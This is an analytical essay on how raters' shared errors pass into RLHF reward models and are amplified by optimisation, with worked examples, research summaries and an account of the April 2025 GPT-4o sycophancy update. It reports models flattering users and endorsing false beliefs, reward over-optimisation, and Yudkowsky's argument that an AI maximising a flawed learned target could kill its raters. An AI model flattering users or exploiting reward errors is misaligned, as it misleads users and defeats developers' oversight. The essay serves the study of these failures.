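Some errors have nothing to do with the responses, such as a slip of the mouse. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) models them as independent reversals. If a rater would choose A with probability p, and each vote flips with probability ε, the recorded vote favours A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a margin of (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Flips multiply the margin by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks it but does not change the winner while ε is below one half. At one half the votes carry no information, and above it the winner reverses. A flip rate of 0.2 with one preference produces the same votes as a rate of 0.8 with the opposite preference, so anyone estimating ε from votes has to assume that it is below one half.

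The table shows the chance that a majority picks the correct answer in the running example, with and without flips.

| Raters | No tilt | No tilt, 20% flips | Tilt of 1.0 | Tilt of 1.0, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 57% | 38% | 43% |
| 11 | 80% | 69% | 20% | 31% |
| 101 | 99.4% | 93% | 0.6% | 7% |

A developer can compensate for flips by adding raters. The number needed grows with the flip rate ε as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so at a 20% flip rate about 280 untilted raters match the 99.4% that the original 101 reached without flips. When the raters share the tilt, flips help slightly because they make a wrong majority less likely.

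Reward models also tolerate a good deal of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, after replacing some of its labels with random ones. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. With every label random, it fell to 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For a choice between two responses, a random label is wrong half the time, so randomizing three quarters of the labels is equivalent to flipping 37.5% of them.

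*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains part of this robustness. In its simulations, votes depend on a weighted sum of the responses' features, and up to 40% of them flip at random. If the features follow a normal distribution, DPO still recovers the correct relative weights of the features. Noise-resistant methods can then improve the scale and calibration of the estimate, but not these relative weights.

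Showing responses in random order can make some systematic errors harmless. If raters have no tilt towards confidence but a tilt of 1.0 towards whichever response appears first, they pick A with probability σ(1.5), or 82%, when it appears first and σ(−0.5), or 38%, when it appears second. Random ordering gives an average of 60%, so A still wins. As long as A is better, the average stays above 50% however strong the tilt towards the first response is. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) generalises this method by randomly swapping the two responses, which turns noise that depends on their order into symmetric noise. The method can't remove a tilt towards confidence, because a response is just as confident in either position.

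The formula for flips fails when their rate depends on content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models flips whose probability depends on the prompt and on how the two responses relate, and *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) studies rates that vary from sample to sample. If raters merely flip more votes on hard pairs, and the rate stays below one half on each pair, every pair keeps its winner. But if flips go mostly one way, the wrong response can win even when the overall flip rate is well below one half. In the running example, the tilt has the same effect as changing 39% of the votes for A into votes for B and leaving every vote for B alone. That changes only about a quarter of all votes, and half as many changes would have produced a tie.

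### Shifted averages and correlated votes

Shared error can shift the average vote, while correlation between votes changes how precisely a given number of votes measures that average. People often describe shared error as "correlated error", which conflates the two problems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate them in their model of strained raters. If a fraction f of votes come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing some kind of response by δ, the average vote moves by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, that is three percentage points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this shift is the same whether or not the raters' votes are correlated.

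Let v be the variance of a single vote and ρ the correlation between any two raters' votes. The average of n votes then has a variance of (v/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the variance that one would get from a smaller number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 no panel is equivalent to more than ten independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups. Each group is equivalent to about 9.6 independent raters, and the whole workforce to about 48. They chose these values for illustration and say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

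The two problems need different remedies, because hiring from many companies helps when tilts vary between companies but not when every company has the same tilt. Suppose that half of all labelling companies train their raters to like confident answers (a tilt of 1.0) and the other half train them to distrust confidence (a tilt of −1.0). The average tilt is zero, but the majority of 101 raters from one randomly chosen company gets the running example right only about half the time, because the result depends on which company was chosen. The correlation within a company is about 0.2, so its entire staff is worth at most five independent raters. If the developer instead hires one rater from each of 101 randomly chosen companies, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If every company's raters have a tilt of 1.0, however, the majority of 101 raters hired this way is right only 0.6% of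 the time.

A low correlation between raters' errors does not mean that pooling will remove them either. In the mixture where 30% of pairs are misleading, the correlation is only about 0.05, which allows for up to 20 effective raters. Large panels still get nearly all of the misleading pairs wrong.

The published measurements come from panels of AI judges, which developers increasingly use alongside or instead of people. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports an average correlation of 0.36 between the errors of 21 judge configurations, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on three datasets about whether one statement follows from others or best explains them. The best single judge beat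 the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two of the datasets, and the panel was ahead by 0.2 points on the third.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members despite having only 2.6 effective votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives even lower caps on effective votes, between 1.4 and 2.0, based on correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges. But these seem to be correlations between the judges' scores rather than their errors, and good judges give similar scores partly because they recognise the same good answers. Human panels may also be more varied, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests that the deficit it found is specific to AI judges.

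### What votes reveal about raters' biases

If the dataset records who cast each vote, a developer can compare raters with one another. In their work on BA-DPO, a version of DPO that estimates raters' tilts during training, Ferrara and colleagues prove how much this comparison can reveal. Their model uses the earlier formula for a vote but replaces quality with a reward function r, which can be any function, and writes rater k's whole tilt, t + d_k, as t_k. As before, a marks the attribute. The developer looks for the r and t_k that maximize the probability of the recorded votes.

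The theorem requires a connected pool of raters. Link two raters if they have both judged the same pair and only one response in that pair has the attribute. The pool is connected if a chain of links joins every rater to every other. Given one best fit, Ferrara and colleagues show that the complete set of best fits is

r + c · a + h, with t_k − c for every rater k

Here c is any number, and h is any function that adds the same amount to both responses in each compared pair. Adding h is harmless because votes depend only on differences between scores. The choice of c matters a great deal, since it changes how much of the score is credited to the attribute rather than to the raters' bias.

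The proof begins with the loss on a vote, −log σ(L), where L is the log-odds of that vote. L is a sum of the unknown parameters, and the loss is strictly convex in L, meaning its graph always curves upwards. If two best fits gave different values of L for some vote, the fit halfway between them would have a lower total loss than either, which is impossible. So all best fits give the same value of L for every vote.

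Suppose that, on a pair where only response B has the attribute, the second of two best fits gives B a reward lead that is larger by c. It must then give each rater who judged the pair a tilt that is smaller by c, or L would change. The change in tilt is the same for all of these raters because the reward does not depend on who is voting. The links extend this shared change from pair to pair until it covers the whole pool. The converse, that any such shift leaves every L unchanged, follows from the argument already made about length.

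Two best fits can therefore differ in their tilts only by a shift that is the same for every rater. The difference between any two raters' tilts is the same in every best fit, and a rater's deviation d_k is the average of that rater's differences from everyone in the pool. This gives the corollary that votes determine the deviations but not the shared tilt t.

The same votes can be explained by confidence being good or by everyone being biased towards it. In the running example, the average rater votes for A with log-odds of −0.5. In one fit, A is better by 0.5 and raters have an average tilt of 1.0 towards confidence. In another, confidence is worth 1.0, so B is better by 0.5, and raters have no average tilt. A rater who is 0.8 more drawn to confidence than the average in one fit is also 0.8 more drawn to it in the other.

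Ferrara and colleagues report that their estimated tilts correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with the tilts they had planted in simulated raters. That is good evidence about how each rater deviates from the shared tilt. But adding a constant to every estimate would leave the correlations unchanged, so they can't show whether the estimate of the shared tilt is right.

The theorem's conditions are easier to meet in some datasets than in others. MultiPref randomly assigns four raters to each comparison, which links the raters through shared comparisons. Most comparisons in InstructGPT's dataset had only one rater, so most raters would share few or no comparisons with others. An unrestricted reward function could then absorb each rater's tilt separately, leaving even the differences between raters uncertain. A real reward model has to score similar responses similarly, which may make the raters comparable,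 but this requires an assumption beyond the theorem's.

A developer can always remove the ambiguity by assuming an answer, for example that confidence never makes a response better, but the votes would fit the opposite assumption equally well.

### Weighting raters by agreement

Another common way to improve pooled votes is to give more weight to reliable raters. Without an answer key, developers usually judge reliability by how much raters agree with each other. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) starts from each annotator's average agreement with the others, then recalculates it so that agreement with reliable annotators counts for more. The method can also include how consistently annotators repeat their own earlier labels.

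When raters share errors, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. In the running example, two untilted raters agree 53% of the time, and so do two raters with a tilt of 1.0, because the tilt only swaps which answer is the favourite. Having a rater repeat the task does not help, since a rater with a steady bias can be perfectly consistent. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with human and AI judges, allows that judges may agree either because the label is correct or because they share a persistent bias.

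The classic approach is the Dawid-Skene model of 1979, which estimates the correct labels and each rater's reliability together. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes the usual procedure. It starts by guessing the correct labels, often using the majority's choices. It then estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, which lists how often the rater gives each label when a particular label is correct. Next, it uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, and it repeats these two steps until the results settle. In the simplest case of two labels, a rater with estimated accuracy s receives a weight of log(s / (1 − s)).

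This works well when the consensus is mostly correct. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre annotators, in which Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7% of labels and majority vote recovered 85.4%. When annotators' error rates depended on the correct category, the gap widened, with Dawid-Skene at 88.1% and majority vote at 79.4%, because Dawid-Skene estimates a separate error rate for each category. Majority vote was already right about four times in five, so Dawid-Skene could start from mostly correct labels.

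When raters share a tilt, the initial labels are wrong in a consistent way. If a large panel supplies those labels for the mixture in which 30% of pairs are like the running example, the majority is right on nearly all the pairs with matching tones and wrong on nearly all the rest. We can now compare a rater whose tilt is 0.2 with one whose tilt is 1.8.

| Rater's tilt | Votes that are correct | Votes that match the majority | Weight |
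|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 1.8 | 50% | 67% | 0.71 |

The strongly tilted rater is no more accurate than a coin flip, yet receives almost three times the weight of the better rater. Repeating the procedure does not correct the mistake, because the next round of labels leans further towards confident answers. The result would be worse if the procedure used only the confident-versus-hedged pairs. The rater with a tilt of 0.2 agrees with the majority on less than half of those pairs, so the model would give this rater a negative weight and count their votes for correct answers as evidence against those answers.

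The cause is the Dawid-Skene model's assumption that raters' errors are independent once the correct label is known. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which makes the same assumption, warns that it may fail when annotators have correlated biases or influence one another. If most raters make the same mistake on the same pairs, the model can most easily account for their agreement by treating their shared answers as correct.

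Researchers have extended the model to handle dependence between raters. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) lists versions for groups of similar workers and for workers whose behaviour is correlated, and adds terms for cognitive bias. Such models can stop a large group of like-minded raters from outvoting everyone else if other raters disagree with the group. When the whole pool shares a tilt, there is no such disagreement to learn from, and Ferrara and colleagues showed that votes cannot determine the average tilt. Agreement weighting treats that average as zero by default, because it measures accuracy against the consensus.

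Starting from known labels avoids that default. The GitHub study initialised its model with 400 human-assigned gold-standard labels, then used it to combine the outputs of two AI classifiers. Such labels can anchor the estimates only if the people who assigned them do not share the error.

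## How a shared error enters the reward and grows during optimisation

A reward model fitted to enough votes reproduces whatever tilt the raters share, and training a policy against it can make the policy favour an attribute more strongly than the raters did. In the running example, a reward model that matches the tilted raters' votes scores the wrong, confident answer 0.5 higher than the correct, hedged one. If the raters' tilts vary as before, the gap shrinks slightly, to about 0.45.

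When most pairs have only one vote, as in InstructGPT's dataset, a reward model has to find features of responses that predict votes across many prompts. Unlike misclicks, a shared bias towards confident-sounding responses makes a confident tone predictive, because it raises the log-odds of a vote for the confident response by the same amount whenever only one of the two sounds confident.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses both stages mathematically. The attribute it studies is agreement with a user's false belief, which a response either endorses or corrects. The same mathematics applies to any other attribute that a response either has or lacks, such as confidence or length.

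### From votes to rewards

Call a pair mixed if one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic, which is the average log-odds with which the agreeing response wins:

B = E[ log( P(y₁ over y₀) / P(y₀ over y₁) ) ]

Here y₁ is a random agreeing response and y₀ is a random correcting response, both from the starting policy, and P is the share of the whole rater population that prefers one to the other.

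If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, then with unlimited votes and a flexible enough reward model, r(y₁) − r(y₀) equals the log-odds of the vote on every pair. Averaging both sides over the mixed pairs shows that B equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of correcting ones. So agreeing responses get the higher mean reward exactly when B is positive.

In the earlier formula for a vote, the log-odds on a mixed pair are the difference in quality plus the tilt. B is therefore the average quality difference plus the average tilt, although Shapira and colleagues interpret it as systematic bias in raters' preferences. A positive B on a question with a known answer does show a factual error, because agreeing with the user is wrong there, but raters can be biased even when B is negative. For example, if correcting responses are better by 1.5 and raters have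 a tilt of 1.0 towards agreement, B is −0.5, and the tilt has removed two thirds of the lead that correct answers should have.

Shapira and colleagues warn that B may not be positive even when agreeing responses win most of their comparisons, because a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of votes overall. But a 60% win rate has log-odds of 0.41 and a 1% win rate has log-odds of −4.6, so B is about −0.09 and agreeing responses get a lower mean reward than corrections.

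They prove that this can happen no matter how large the share of wins is, but when the share is large, it requires an unusual voting pattern. If 90% of agreeing responses won 80% of the time, the remaining 10% would have to win fewer than four votes in a million to make B negative. In practice, this matters mostly where raters only mildly prefer agreement.

Real votes also don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing responses 0.07 lower on average. The votes form a cycle. One agreeing response beats one correction 98% of the time, that correction beats a second correction 94% of the time, and the second correction beats the agreeing response 64% of the time. A reward model gives each response a single score, which can't reproduce a cycle, so it can only approximate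 these votes.

They also bound how much damage such a compromise can do. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted vote shares on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If shares range from 10% to 90% and the average error is five percentage points, the last term is about 0.56. B = 1.0 would then guarantee a positive gap, but the running example's value of 0.5 would not. Because the bound is a worst case, the gap could easily be positive even without the guarantee.

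Unlike length or confidence, agreement depends on what the user believes. Raters may favour whichever response sides with the user, so B can be positive on every prompt about a political dispute and would not cancel out even if the dataset contained equally many prompts from each side.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might do this either because they find agreement more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or because they hold the same misconception. Under the second explanation, the tilt should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since the same mistaken belief then shapes both the question and the vote. They conjecture that models trained on prompt writers' votes become more sycophantic than models trained on independent raters' votes, but they don't test this.

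### From rewards to behaviour

In the formulas that follow, β is still the strength of the KL penalty, so a small β means strong optimisation. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of that strength, so their β is large when optimisation is strong.

As before, the best policy gives each response its starting probability times a weight, w(y) = exp(r(y)/β), divided by Z, the average weight under the starting policy. Let g(y) be any measurement of a response, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Write E₀ for an average over the starting policy and E* for an average over the trained one. Then

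E*[g] = E₀[g · w] / Z

Subtracting E₀[g] from both sides and using Z = E₀[w] gives

E*[g] − E₀[g] = ( E₀[g · w] − E₀[g] · E₀[w] ) / Z = Cov₀(g, w) / Z

The covariance is positive when responses with the attribute tend to have larger weights. So training increases agreement exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among responses from the starting policy.

For an attribute that is either present or absent, the identity becomes easier to read. Let p₁ be the share of starting responses that have the attribute and p₀ the share that don't, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights in the two groups. The change in the attribute's share is then

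p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

When optimisation is weak (β is large), the weight is close to 1 + r/β and the change is approximately Cov₀(g, r)/β. For an attribute that is either present or absent, this equals p₁ · p₀ · (mean reward gap)/β. A positive mean reward gap therefore makes the attribute more common, at least while β is large enough. Shapira and colleagues use this simpler condition to connect training to votes. If Bradley-Terry holds, the sign of B determines the direction of the change.

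Suppose two responses are equally good, but only one is confident, and raters with a tilt of 1.0 choose it 73% of the time. The reward model then scores it 1.0 higher. If the starting policy gives each response half the time, training multiplies the odds of the confident one by exp(1/β):

- At β = 1, the policy gives it 73% of the time, the same share as in the votes.
- At β = 0.5, the figure is 88%.
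- At β = 0.25, it is 98%.

Optimisation amplifies the raters' preference for confidence. The raters would accept the less confident response about a quarter of the time, but a policy trained at β = 0.25 hardly ever gives it. The approximation for weak optimisation works well at β = 10, where it and the exact formula both give 52.5%. At β = 0.25 the approximation gives 150%, so the exact formula is needed.

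The same arithmetic also amplifies good judgement. In the running example, raters with no tilt would choose the correct answer 62% of the time, and a policy that started at even odds and was trained on their votes at β = 0.25 would choose it 88% of the time. When the raters have the tilt, a policy trained the same way on their votes gives the wrong answer 88% of the time. A developer who weakens the penalty to make more use of the raters' knowledge therefore also amplifies their shared mistakes.

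DPO has the same property, because its loss is lowest when the change in the log-odds between two responses equals the vote's log-odds divided by β.

### When the average reward misleads

When optimisation is strong, the type of response with the lower mean reward can become more common, because the exponential gives most of its weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every correcting response has a reward of 1, while agreeing responses have a reward of 0, except for one in 20 that has a reward of 3. The mean reward is 1 for correcting and 0.15 for agreeing. Starting from an even split, the share of agreeing responses falls to 42% at β = 1, consistent with the difference in means, but rises to 74% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.25. Nearly all of that 99% comes from the rare responses with a reward of 3.

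Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which agreement has the higher average reward but stronger optimisation favours correction because a few rare corrections are highly rewarded. In both cases, a developer who checks only the average reward of each group can fail to predict the effect of stronger optimisation.

Stronger optimisation also reverses the result in the earlier example where agreement won 54% of votes but had the lower mean reward. If agreement and disagreement start out equally common, agreement becomes less common only when β is above roughly 10. At lower values it becomes more common, reaching 57% at β = 1, because the absurd responses drop out and the mildly preferred ones remain. A negative B therefore rules out a rise in agreement only when optimisation is weak.

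Developers can also optimise against a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, they draw N responses from the starting policy and return the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of starting responses whose reward is no higher than that of y. For y to win, the other N − 1 draws must all score no higher, which happens with probability U(y) to the power N − 1. Any of the N draws can be the winner, so, ignoring ties,

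E_N[g] − E₀[g] = N · Cov₀( g, U^(N−1) )

where E_N is the average over the selected responses. The formula contains only a response's rank, so the size of a reward gap matters only insofar as it changes the ranking. Suppose that 10% of starting responses are confident and each of them scores above every hedged one, even by a hair. Selection then returns a confident response 34% of the time with N = 4, 81% with N = 16 and 99.9% with N = 64. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, a tiny gap has a tiny effect unless β is tiny too. In practice the two groups' rewards overlap, which slows the growth under selection.

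### What limits the growth

Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p₁ · p₀ is close to zero when the starting policy almost always behaves the same way. For example, a model that already knows the answer and rarely defers to the user produces few agreeing responses for training to promote. They conclude that this effectively eliminates amplification, which is true for mild optimisation but not in general. The table shows how often the trained policy's responses have an attribute whose reward gap is 1.0.

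| Share before training | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |

If 1% of the starting policy's answers have the attribute, it stays rare at β = 1, but at β = 0.25 it appears in more than a third of the optimised policy's answers. At β = 0.1, which is outside the table, it would appear in over 99%. A low starting share delays the growth, but optimisation can still promote any response unless the starting policy never gives it.

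A strong penalty limits the growth from any starting point, as the β = 4 column shows, but it also limits everything else the policy could learn from the votes by the same factor.

When the reward gap is negative, optimisation makes the attribute rarer. This is the most useful of the three limits because stronger optimisation then helps, provided that no rare, high-scoring responses overturn the average. The tilt still does harm, however. If correcting responses are better by 1.5 and the tilt towards agreement is 1.0, then at β = 0.5, from an even start, the policy corrects the user 73% of the time, compared with 95% without the tilt. A developer who compared the model before and after training would see sycophancy fall and might reasonably conclude that the raters had no bias towards agreement.

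### Over-optimisation

Researchers worried about optimising a flawed reward long before this analysis, and the KL penalty is partly a response to the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace the later history. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues showed that optimising a policy against an imperfect learned reward can degrade its true performance, and derived scaling laws for the effect. This effect, known as reward over-optimisation, is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Rafailov and colleagues later found related effects in methods like DPO.

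Older research found that classifiers can also amplify bias, without optimising a reward. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Zhao and colleagues showed that image classifiers can link gender with certain activities more strongly than their training data do. Hall and colleagues found that this amplification varies with the model's capacity, the length of training and the amount of data, and that more data doesn't steadily reduce it. So a reward model might exaggerate a bias in the votes before optimisation starts. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues leaves this out because it assumes that the reward model fits the votes as well as possible.

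Over-optimisation and the growth of a shared error are easy to confuse because both get worse as β falls. Over-optimisation can come from the gap between the reward model and the raters. A model fitted to a limited number of votes will overrate some responses by accident, and strong optimisation makes those responses more likely. The raters would dislike them if they saw them. More votes and a better reward model reduce this problem.

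A shared error can grow without such a gap. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited votes and exact optimisation, and the attribute still grows. In the running example, new votes from the same raters would favour the trained policy over the starting one, by a wider margin as β falls, even though more of its answers are false. Shapira and colleagues add that real training has both problems at once, and that over-optimisation could change the effect they predict.

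Average scores against a correct answer key may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the starting policy gives each response half the time in the earlier mixture, where 70% of pairs have matching tones and 30% are like the running example.

| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when tones match | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| Correct when the wrong answer is the confident one | 50% | 38% | 12% |
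| Correct overall | 50% | 55% | 65% |

Overall accuracy improves as the developer optimises further, but the policy gets steadily worse on one recognisable kind of question. The developer would notice this only if they thought to test that kind of question separately.

### What reward models have learned

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured which features of a text earn reward from two small reward models published by the open-source project OpenAssistant. The texts came from Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. One model had trained only on other preference data, and the other had trained on Anthropic's pairs as well. GPT-4-turbo labelled each text for 19 features, including the two intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and others such as eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues then regressed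 the reward on these labels. A feature's coefficient, which they call its imprint, is the extra reward that a text with the feature gets over a text for the same prompt without it, if the other labels are the same.

Training on Anthropic's pairs raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. So the model learned from the votes roughly what its developers wanted, and the preference for style that it had already picked up elsewhere weakened but did not disappear. The remaining imprint of 0.81 can't be read as a tilt of the same size, because eloquent answers may be better in ways that a yes-or-no label for helpfulness misses, and because the labels came from another AI model, whose errors the regression inherits.

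The newer reward model still preferred the response that the human had rejected in 26% of pairs, down from 43%. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, a term that may overstate the problem. If the log-odds of a rater preferring the better response were 1.0 in every pair, a perfect reward model would contradict 27% of the recorded votes because of rater noise alone. GPT-4-turbo's labels showed no preference in 73% of pairs, and the researchers confirmed by reading pairs themselves that the two texts were often hard to tell apart.

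Some of those disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. GPT-4-turbo's choice matched the human vote on only 34% of the pairs where both reward models contradicted that vote, compared with 86% of the pairs where both agreed with it (excluding pairs where GPT-4-turbo had no preference). Revel and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that the votes sometimes contradict. But the two models can agree and still be wrong, as human raters can.

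A rewriting experiment gives better evidence that tone matters apart from content. The researchers had a language model change the style of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, and analysed only the texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human votes fell from 74% to 71%. Among the style changes tested, only changes in sentiment had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model would newly contradict the human vote rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred response became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected response became more positive. These effects are small, but the rewrites were meant to preserve meaning, so differences in quality are less likely to explain them than to explain the regression result.

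Shapira and colleagues looked for a reward gap in favour of agreement. They used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public benchmark. Each came with either a user's belief ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's previous answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first and correct any mistake. They then scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

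The reward models usually gave correction a higher mean reward than agreement, but on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, agreeing with a misconception scored higher. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Part of that minority may reflect style, which is a serious possibility given the rewriting experiment. The two instructions may have produced different tones as well as different claims, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Agreement was also probably not always an error. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of their templates the user suggests the correct answer.

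They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, drew N responses to each prompt from a different model and selected the response with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on the positive-gap prompts and less often on the negative-gap ones.

That result is partly built in, since the same reward model measured the gap and chose the responses. But the gap was measured on responses that other models had been instructed to write, and it still carried over to what a new model says without such instructions, which wasn't guaranteed. Shapira and colleagues also found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than before. This fits the theory, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show that a reward gap caused the increase. No human voted in any of these experiments,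 so they test only the step from rewards to behaviour, and the evidence for the step from votes to rewards is mathematical.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the updated model told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

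OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains more simply that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

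Invented numbers can illustrate how adding one signal could have had such a large effect, since OpenAI has not published its real ones. Suppose that the primary signal scores agreement 0.5 lower than correction, that user feedback scores it 1.0 higher, and that the developer trains on a weighted average of the two with β = 0.1. The policy starts out equally likely to agree or correct. With 30% of the weight on user feedback, the combined gap is −0.05 and the trained policy agrees 38% of the time. With 40%, the gap is +0.1 and the policy agrees 73% of the time. A modest change in weighting can therefore turn the gap from negative to positive, and strong optimisation makes the difference visible in the policy's behaviour.

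The tests before release did not stop the update. OpenAI says its standard evaluations generally looked good and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company went with the positive results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, add that users in the trial preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. If approval is biased towards flattery, a trial that measures approval will have the same bias as the training signal, so it can't be an independent check on that signal.

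A shared error in user feedback is plausible but unproven. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own. It doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal while keeping everything else the same, which it would need to do to separate the signal's effect from those of the other changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite and write that teams at the company found the cause, which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but they don't describe how the teams established this.

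The feedback also differed from the votes in the theory in that users rated single responses to their own messages, whereas hired raters usually compare two responses to a stranger's prompt. Shapira and colleagues would expect the most sycophancy when users give feedback this way, so the episode fits their conjecture but can't confirm it without a comparison group.

Evidence also suggests that the new signal was not the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. User ratings may have contributed to the restored version's sycophancy as well, since OpenAI describes them as a regular part of how it shapes its models. OpenAI does not explain in either of its statements how that version became sycophantic.

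## What the training target becomes when raters err predictably

When raters share an error, developers who train on their votes are no longer aiming at quite what they wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that for a sufficiently powerful AI this difference is fatal. The argument is item 20 in his "List of Lethalities", which survives in a later edited version as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. It is a single dense paragraph, and it goes roughly like this:

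1. Human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
2. The best explanation of their ratings predicts these errors along with the sound judgements.
3. So a system that learns the ratings perfectly learns an unfaithful description of what people want.
4. A system that perfectly maximises what it has learned kills the people who did the rating.

### From predictable errors to a fatal target

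Some rater errors are as regular as Yudkowsky says, and simple to describe. For example, crowdworkers miss more false claims when the tone is confident. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) reports that reward models often weight length or agreement with the user more heavily than factual correctness, and attributes much of this to unreliable annotators. Other errors, such as the PRISM rater's wildly different scores for the same empty greeting, have no such pattern.

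Training minimizes the loss on the raters' votes, so the model that best explains those votes also predicts the raters' errors. In the running example, a model that scores answers only on quality predicts that the correct, hedged answer wins 62% of votes, but it wins 38%. The model's average loss on those votes is 0.785, worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving each answer a 50% chance. A model that also accounts for the raters' tilt towards confidence has a loss of 0.663.

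Compactness matters because a short rule can improve predictions on thousands of votes. In the mixture where 70% of pairs have matching tones and 30% are like the running example, a model that identifies the better response but ignores tone does best by giving that response a 55% chance of winning the vote, for an average loss of 0.688 nats. Adding the tilt lowers the loss to 0.663 nats, which saves about 0.037 bits per vote. If the extra rule takes 100 bits to write down, the total saving exceeds its length after about 2,700 votes. Memorising a single misclick saves only a bit or two, which is less than it takes to specify which vote it was. Neural networks don't literally minimise description length, but they too reduce their loss more by learning a pattern that recurs.

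Whether a reward model's learned description of human preferences is unfaithful depends on the standard used to judge it. Raters may simply like longer answers, so a learned preference for length is not necessarily an error. A preference for confident falsehoods is much harder to defend as a matter of taste.

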